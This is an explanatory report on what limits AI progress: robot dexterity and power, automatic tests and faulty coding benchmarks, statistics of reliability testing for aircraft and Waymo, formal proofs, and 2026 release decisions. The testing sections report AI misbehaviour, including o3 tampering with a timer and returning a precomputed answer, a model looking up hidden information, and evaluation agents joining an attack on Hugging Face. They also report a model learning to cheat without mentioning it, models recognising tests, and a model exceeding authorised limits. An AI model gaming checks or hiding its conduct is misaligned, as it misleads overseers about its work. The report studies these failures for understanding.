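Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the objects instead of the hand. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers developed together, and that suction is now the easiest and fastest way to pick up the packages. This works in a warehouse, but a carer's robot has to handle buttons, spoons and medicine bottles made for human fingers.

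### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries store around 200 watt-hours per kilogram once the casing and electronics are included. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery therefore weighs about 10 kilograms. If the robot's body uses 500 watts on average, the battery lasts

2,000 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts = 4 hours.

An onboard computer that draws 130 watts cuts the robot's running time to 3.2 hours per charge. An eight-hour shift on one charge would require about 5 kilowatt-hours, or 25 kilograms of battery, and carrying the extra weight would use still more energy.

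Battery chemistry limits how much energy a robot can carry. Body fat holds about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a robot's battery. Muscles turn only about a quarter of that energy into work, but this is still far more than any rechargeable battery can supply per kilogram. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since packs for electric cars cost a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour, and running a 630-watt robot uses about 6 cents of electricity an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

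A factory robot can plug in where it stands or swap batteries, so it doesn't need to last a whole shift on one charge. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes. Longer battery life is essential mainly for robots that work far from a charger, such as in a forest or an earthquake zone.

### Thinking on board or far away

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, draws up to 130 watts. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 273 gigabytes a second. The two best models in the PhAIL test have about 3 billion parameters each. At 16 bits per parameter, each takes up about 6 gigabytes, so Thor could read either one about 45 times a second. These models plan several movements at a time, so their poor results in PhAIL are unlikely to come from a lack of suitable onboard computers.

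More capable models are harder to run on a robot. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits easily in Thor's memory, but Thor could produce at most 20 tokens a second with it. A trillion-parameter model would need about four times Thor's memory. A robot, like a phone, also cannot share each memory read among many users, because it responds to a single stream of events in one place. People also respond to a single stream, and Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that human senses can take in about 2 gigabytes a second, from which people produce only about 10 bits a second of deliberate action.

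Running the model remotely saves power but adds delay. If our robot kept only a 30-watt computer for sending video and controlling its joints, its battery would last 3.8 hours instead of 3.2. But with a 200-millisecond delay, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres before a correction arrives, and a dropped cup falls 20 centimetres. By comparison, people tighten a slipping grip in less than a tenth of a second.

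Engineers can avoid most of this trouble by dividing the work. The robot handles balance, grip and collisions itself, and a larger model in a data centre plans its next action. This works if the robot can stop safely when the connection fails. A robot holding a frail person halfway out of bed cannot stop safely, so it would need enough intelligence on board to finish the movement.

### What robots do for pay

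Independent measurements of robots at work are rare. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that developers keep up to date. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on robot models and found that they typically tested each task only 10 to 20 times and that none gave confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

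PhAIL is better evidence, but it comes from Positronic Robotics, a company that develops robot software, and it tests freely available models in a laboratory. Some company systems appear to do much better, such as Gemini Robotics 2.5, which had a 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz in 2026. That rate is useful if someone can deal with the other 4%, but at 60 parts an hour there would still be more than two failures an hour.

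Humanoids had also begun doing factory work by then. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's South Carolina factory in about 1,250 hours of running time. That is about 72 parts an hour in one repetitive job, by the company's own count. Brooks, whose current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, predicted in 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. The BMW trial does not refute his prediction, because Figure did not show that the work was profitable and loading metal sheets takes little dexterity.

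Specialised robots are much further ahead. If Goldberg's 22 years of data from Ambi's machines are years of continuous running, the machines sorted about 520 packages an hour, roughly eight times the rate of the best model in PhAIL. He says they drop a few packages an hour, which would be less than 1% of the total. Packages are easier to handle than loose scissors and batteries, and Goldberg has a stake in the company. Even so, these machines do paid work at a useful speed without humanlike hands or general-purpose intelligence.

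## Automatic tests as a means of training and measuring AI

An automatic test is a program that accepts or rejects an output without human judgement. Developers can use such tests to train a model on its own attempts and to measure what it can do. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a program sorts a list correctly, and can repeat the check millions of times, but a person usually has to look at a towel to see whether a robot has folded it properly. This difference helps explain why AI has improved faster at programming and mathematics than at most other work. Because tests are used for both training and measurement, the claim that advanced AI must wait for better software testing could mean that models cannot improve without better tests, or that nobody can tell whether they have improved.

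### How a model learns from a test

Reinforcement learning from automatic tests repeats a short cycle:

1. Developers give the model a task, such as a bug report and the program that contains the bug.
2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. The test runs on each attempt and gives it a score of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

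In a widely used version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If 2 of 16 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so developers need tasks the model can already do occasionally.

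In 2025 DeepSeek used automatic tests to train R1-Zero, without first training it on worked solutions, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek scored the attempts with fixed rules instead of a second neural network because it expected the model to learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### Which fields have good tests

A test is useful for training if it takes little compute to run and is hard to pass with a wrong answer. Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting both conditions. When a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a proof checker verifies every step against fixed rules of logic. Unit tests for software are weaker because they run part of a program on a few chosen inputs, and the program may still fail on others.

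| Work | How to check it | Time needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof checker | Seconds | A theorem that does not say what its author meant |
| Programs | Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Errors on other inputs, code that is hard to maintain |
| Problems with a numerical answer | Comparison with the known answer | Under a second | Bad reasoning that reaches the right number |
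| New materials | Laboratory experiments | Days to years | Problems in manufacturing or long-term use |
| Legal or medical advice | A human or AI judge | Seconds to hours | Convincing errors |
| Choosing a research direction | Waiting for results | Months to years | What another direction would have produced |

Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests.

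How easily a program can check the work only partly explains how well AI does it. According to METR (2026), time horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly. Better tests would not by themselves improve that perception. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of its tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for running finished models, even though code is usually easier to test. This comparison is rough, because the tasks probably also differed in length and difficulty.

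### What a faulty test does

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a test passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are correct is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69.

Nearly a third of the rewards therefore go to wrong answers. The problem is worse on harder tasks, where there are more wrong answers for each right one.

| How often the model is right | Rewards that are correct, if 5% of wrong answers pass | If 0.5% pass |
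|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |

If a model answers correctly only 1% of the time, an automatic test can pass no more than about 1 in 1,900 wrong answers for 95% of the rewards to go to correct ones. A test that is good enough for today's training tasks may therefore be too lenient for harder ones.

Random scoring mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because they reward different behaviour each time. A model can learn to exploit a consistent flaw. If an attempt happens to pass by changing the test file, training makes that trick more likely, so it appears in more attempts and earns more rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to satisfy the test instead of doing the task.

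In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on one group of tasks but 30% on another, where it could usually see the code that calculated its score. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and tampered with the timer.

The problem persists in newer models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by looking up hidden information. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

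Developers can guard against cheating by hiding the tests, using several at once and having people inspect suspicious successes. Punishing a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning is riskier. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

### Training without strict tests

In *SERA* (2026), Shen, Tormoen, Dettmers and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that strict tests are sometimes unnecessary. They trained Qwen 3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, by distillation from a larger model's work on software.

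The teacher works on each example twice. It first receives a program, a randomly chosen function and a vague claim that a bug is related to that function. The program may well have no such bug, and Dettmers calls the instruction "ridiculous", but the teacher finds something to improve, such as a missing check or untidy code. It then writes a description of its change. On the second attempt, it sees only the description and the original program, and tries to make the same change again. The team compares the two sets of changes, called patches:

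r = lines of the first patch that also appear in the second ÷ lines in the first patch.

If the first patch has ten lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.6. A strict check accepts only r = 1, while a "soft" one might accept any r of at least 0.5, and neither requires unit tests.

The team tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With 32,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), the original Qwen model solved 24.4% and SERA-32B solved 49.5%. The teacher, GLM-4.6, solved 60.8%. With 64,000 tokens, SERA-32B solved 54.2%. Shen and colleagues calculate that their method can match SkyRL-Agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning, at a 26th of the cost.

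The team trained SERA-32B on examples that it had not checked for overlap, and used the 0.5 threshold only for versions that specialise in a single program. In a separate experiment with up to 7,400 examples, strictly checked, softly checked and unchecked data all gave similar results. But the team trained each version only three times, and estimates that three runs are too few to reliably detect differences of less than two or three percentage points, so strict checking might have a small benefit that the experiment missed.

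Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn useful skills from an incorrect patch, such as finding the relevant part of a large program and turning a request into an edit. Dettmers adds that a colleague experienced in reinforcement learning told him that training on incorrect data often works in that field too.

SERA is weaker evidence about the most capable models, because it learns from a stronger teacher. The company behind GLM-4.6 trained the earlier GLM-4.5 models using reinforcement learning with automatic tests, so SERA probably benefits indirectly from strict tests. Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve a model when no stronger teacher exists, and that checking may start to matter once a model has learned what it can from unchecked examples.

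They also found that overlap with the human-written fix closely tracked test results across 1,036 evaluations, and proposed it as an easily computed measure of correctness. But two programmers can fix the same bug with entirely different lines, and because the comparison used the average scores of whole evaluations, it does not show that overlap predicts whether a particular patch works.

### Graded judgements in place of a test

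Where no exact test exists, developers can train a model on grades that an AI judge gives using a rubric. A rubric lists the points a good answer should contain and gives each a weight. If three points are worth 5, 3 and 2, and the judge finds the first and last in an answer, the answer scores 7 out of 10. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI used rubrics to train a model on medical questions. It scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than when they trained on a single overall rating from an AI judge. HealthBench also uses rubrics and an AI judge, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that style of marking.

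DeepSeek took a similar approach to proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot read. For DeepSeekMath-V2, also from 2025, it trained one model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, starting from experts' grades. It then trained another to write proofs that earned high grades. The grader could have earned rewards by inventing errors, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the errors it reported were real. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

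This is good evidence that an imperfect judge can teach a model difficult skills. However, experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid, whereas they often disagree about which research project to fund.

### Faults in the coding benchmarks

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or request and the change that programmers made in response. A model is given the report or request but not the tests, and its solution must pass every test. Many of the tests were written to check one particular change, so other good solutions can fail them.

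OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not require. One expected a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned.
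- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not request.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. Models could also pass faulty tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some original problems or fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

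OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

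If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 72.6% from the sound ones, so at least 8 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the figure is at least 14 points. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which would also do harm in training. The agents identified such tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

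Better models can help find such faults. OpenAI used agents to run the tests and inspect each program. Checking this thoroughly would once have been too expensive. But OpenAI's human reviewers still found more broken tasks than the agents did.

Even a sound test may leave out much of what an employer wants. METR finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real software tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. Naam argues that automatic scoring also biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, because those are the ones a program can mark.

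### The cost of longer tasks

METR's benchmark has a different problem, a shortage of difficult tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes its expansion from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a skilled person eight hours or longer. Only five take 16 hours or longer, so one extra success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore treats horizons beyond 16 hours as unreliable. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. By February, METR (2026) considered the expanded set nearly saturated.

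Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts at every task. If half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours, it would need 300 attempts, or 12,000 hours of work, which would cost $1.2 million at $100 an hour. With 160-hour tasks, the cost would be $4.8 million, and each attempt would take a month of full-time work, during which a better model might appear.

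AI companies could easily pay these sums. Finding enough qualified people is harder, and so is designing a month-long task that a newcomer to the project can do without asking colleagues for information. Testing a model also usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR has to check for cheating and technical faults.

One way to save money is to use an existing program as the test. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the original supplies the correct outputs. Agents have rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which Epoch AI and METR estimate would take a person weeks. But most long projects have no finished original to compare with, so success at MirrorCode may not carry over to them.

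METR has also tried replacing the pass mark with a measure of value for money. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget above which people achieve more than an AI agent for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The measure doesn't require an estimate of how long a task takes, but it does require a precisely measurable result.

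OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses trained reviewers instead of strict tests to grade professional work, which takes a great deal of human time. Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even with METR's longer tasks from November 2026.

### Where further progress needs better tests

Existing tests have been good enough to train models to an expert level in parts of programming and mathematics, so better tests were not a prerequisite there. Better tests could still make training cheaper, especially on difficult tasks, where correct answers can be so rare that a few false passes outnumber them. Developers who turn public software projects into training tasks probably encounter many of the faults that OpenAI found in the benchmarks.

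Developers need better feedback for training AI in medicine, law, management and research strategy, though not necessarily from automatic tests. People learn these jobs by imitating others and seeing the results of their decisions, and a model could in principle do the same. But current training methods need many attempts, so the model would learn slowly if each result took months. Human ratings, rubrics and AI graders can provide some of the missing feedback if they score good answers above merely persuasive ones. This becomes harder as the model surpasses its judges, which is when better testing is most likely to be a prerequisite for further capability.

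Better measurement helps developers choose between training methods, though it is not strictly a prerequisite for advanced AI, since a model can have an ability that nobody has measured. Shen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about 1.2 percentage points, while the improvements claimed in research on coding agents are often only 1 to 3 points. A developer who relies on a single run can easily adopt the worse method.

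## How much testing shows that a system is reliable

A few extra runs are often enough to tell which of two models is better. Showing that a model almost never fails takes far more testing, because rare failures take a long time to appear. How much more depends on the failure rate users can accept, which for an aircraft's control computer may be one failure in a billion hours.

### The rule of three

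Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Setting this to 5% gives the number of trials that a system with failure rate p would survive only one time in twenty:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3/p.

After 3/p trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

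| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure | Time, if each trial is an hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the last figure to 34 years. But one failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, and a second raises it to 6.3/p.

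By the same formula, 300 trials have a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 100 uses, so common failures take few trials to find.

### Why testing cannot certify an aircraft's computer

The billion-hour target for airliners is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single type of critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

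Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached similar conclusions in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce their first failure.

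Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the aircraft requirement and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first. On a military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a twelvefold increase in total testing time made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long.

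Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli show that shared failures can be too rare to appear in a century of testing and still make the system hundreds of times less reliable than it would be if failures were independent.

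Littlewood and Strigini also estimate how reliable a system is after t hours without a failure. With no other information, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so it has an even chance of running for as long again. Anyone who wants to claim much more needs other evidence, such as the developer's record, but even a good record does not help enough. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, ten successful products in a row give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success.

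Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the aircraft standard in 1.3 years. Computers have since made simulated tests much cheaper. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is correct.

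### How aviation copes

Aviation regulators don't ask manufacturers to prove a numerical failure rate for software, and the people who wrote the certification standard concluded that no available method could support one. The standard instead covers how developers work, including how they document requirements, review code and test each requirement. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summarised this approach as adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this description a caricature, while others used the two researchers' argument to defend the standard.

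Manufacturers can also rely less on any one program by changing proven designs gradually and adding simple, independent backups. UK nuclear guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check that rate with 30,000 trials, and any further protection has to come from a separate safety system.

Airliners have flown safely with computerised controls for decades, which is good evidence that careful development can produce very reliable software. But most of that evidence came after the aircraft entered service.

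### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars are easier to assess because people crash much more often than critical aircraft computers fail. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used this rate to calculate how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it is at least as safe:

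3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Showing that the cars drive better than people would take much longer.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match people | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
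| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection is weak for the 11-billion-mile figure, since a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance. It doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't use the normal distribution.

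Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, which would bring the total to at least 340 million by early November. But Waymo's record does not pass Kalra and Paddock's simplest test, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In at least two of them, another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

The data on less severe crashes are much stronger.

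| Crashes per million miles, to March 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

The 94% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

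An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, is more persuasive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

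### Routes and comparison groups

These comparisons depend on which human driving the researchers use. Waymo's cars spend more time in busy districts than the average driver does, so Waymo raises the human crash rate it uses for comparison to reflect where its cars go. In San Francisco the adjusted rate is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, three times the Los Angeles figure. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on Waymo's statistical model. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because it lacks data on when people drive.

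Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.66 per million miles and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%, so this assumption cannot explain most of the difference.

The human group also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo says it uses all drivers because it wants to know how its cars change current road safety. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than an alert person in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims.

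The results also come mainly from city streets in places with little snow, and remote staff could advise the cars in unclear situations. The results may therefore not apply to a car driving without remote help on an icy mountain road.

### Collecting evidence in use

Paying passengers let Waymo run thousands of cars, so in a few years it has driven as far as Kalra and Paddock's hundred-car test fleet would in about 15 years. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Minor crashes are common enough to reveal a system that drives badly while the fleet is still small. Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of gradual approach, with pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

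The drawback is that the public faces the risk before anyone has measured it. Average crash rates can also hide particular faults. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody was hurt, so the fault did not show up in the injury statistics.

Adding up miles also assumes that every mile is evidence about the same system. In an exchange quoted by Derek M. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but says it requires that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo changes both when it updates its software and enters new cities. Its long record is therefore good evidence that its development process works, but weaker evidence about any rare fault in the newest version.

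Regulators need better data too. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and the other companies did not publish their mileage.

### Why general AI is harder to test

One hour of city driving is a fair sample of the next, but a general AI system has no typical hour of use. One customer asks it for a poem and the next gives it control of a company's servers. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers cannot apply a reliability figure from one kind of use to another. If a model passes 3,000 tests on tax questions, testers still cannot use those results to estimate its failure rate in chemistry.

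In three days, a popular model used a million times a day reaches the 3 million trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Judging the results is harder, because a wrong legal argument, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for years. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each answer, checking 3 million would take 500,000 hours and cost $50 million at $100 an hour. The developer would probably replace the model before the checking was finished, since leading companies now release new versions every few months.

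A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a crude example: before 2015, the company programmed them to reduce their emissions only during official tests. AI models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could in effect pick out the test from a pair of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, about 83% of the time. This weakens the assumption that tests are a fair sample of use, though it does not prove that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

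Two AI systems can make the same mistake, so checking one with another has the same problem that Butler and Finelli found with separately written programs. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one large set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote between models will therefore miss many errors.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

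Errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

To finish a 100-step task 95% of the time, an agent would need to get 99.95% of the steps right. An agent that gets 99% of them right has only a 37% chance of finishing. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step, which gives it a 90% chance of finishing.

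This is why the 50% time horizon is a poor measure of reliability. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks but an 80% horizon of about four hours. The table extends those figures to higher success rates in two ways. One way is to assume a constant risk of a fatal error per minute, and the other is to fit METR's curve to both figures.

| Success rate | Task length, constant risk | Task length, METR's curve |
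|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 minute |

Both methods suggest that an agent that can often do two days' work can be trusted without supervision for only a few minutes at 99% reliability. The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. Agents may do better on routine work they have practised and worse on messy tasks inside companies, where Naam estimated even the 80% horizon at 9 to 16 minutes.

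An employer can often manage with an unreliable agent if its work is easy to check. If an agent succeeds half the time, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success, and a good automatic test can pick it out. This does not work for irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting a database.

### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. They then prove that the code meets it, usually with a proof checker.

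The best-known example of software proved to match its specification is seL4, the core of an operating system. An Australian team completed the proof in 2009. It covered roughly 8,700 lines of code, ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. There is evidence from CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into instructions for processors, that such proofs are useful. Researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. After six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert that had been proved correct.

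Systems that have been proved correct can still have bugs. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues provided some evidence in 2017 by finding 16 bugs in three systems with correctness proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the checking tools and the surrounding code that the proofs relied on.

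Size is another obstacle to proof. The Linux kernel has thousands of times as many lines as seL4, and few programmers write code with proof in mind. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

Nobody designs a neural network line by line, so researchers try to prove how its outputs depend on its inputs. In many networks, each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-unit networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For example, they proved that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network always advises a sharp right turn.

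Newer tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. They mostly prove that very small changes to a particular picture will not change its label, but this does not show that the label is right. Leading language models are vastly larger, and nobody has proved anything comparable about how they behave in general use.

### What AI-written proofs changed

AI has made proofs about ordinary programs much easier to write. In mid-2025, the best general-purpose model on the VERINA benchmark proved programs correct on the first attempt less than 5% of the time. That summer, AI systems from Harmonic and ByteDance proved most of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the formal language Lean. In early 2026, a Lean developer used Claude to rewrite the compression program zlib and prove that decompressing a file always recovers the original. In October, OpenAI released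 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

This suggests a way around the difficulty of proving things about a neural network. An untrusted AI can write a program together with its proof, and the user needs to trust only the proof checker and the specification. If this becomes routine, the 20 years of work behind seL4 will be a poor guide to how much work future proofs take.

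People still have to specify exactly what they want. In late 2025 Harmonic's system proved a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the problem he had meant. Such a mistake is more serious in an aircraft. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The software largely did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

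A compression program can be specified in one line, but nobody can write down in Lean what counts as sound medical advice. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that developers prove an AI's actions safe against a mathematical model of the world. The proof would be only as reliable as that model. Engineers might be able to build an adequate model for a chemical plant, but it is hard to see how they could build one for an assistant that deals with people.

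### Release decisions in 2026

Without proofs, AI companies rely on tests to decide what to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Earlier that month OpenAI had given only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, because tests showed that they reached "Critical", the highest risk level in the company's safety rules. The concern with GPT-6.1 was whether the model would do only what users had authorised, rather than what it was capable of.

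Both decisions used testing to find fairly common problems, which is what it does best. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if that model passed every test its predecessor failed, a few thousand successful runs could not rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

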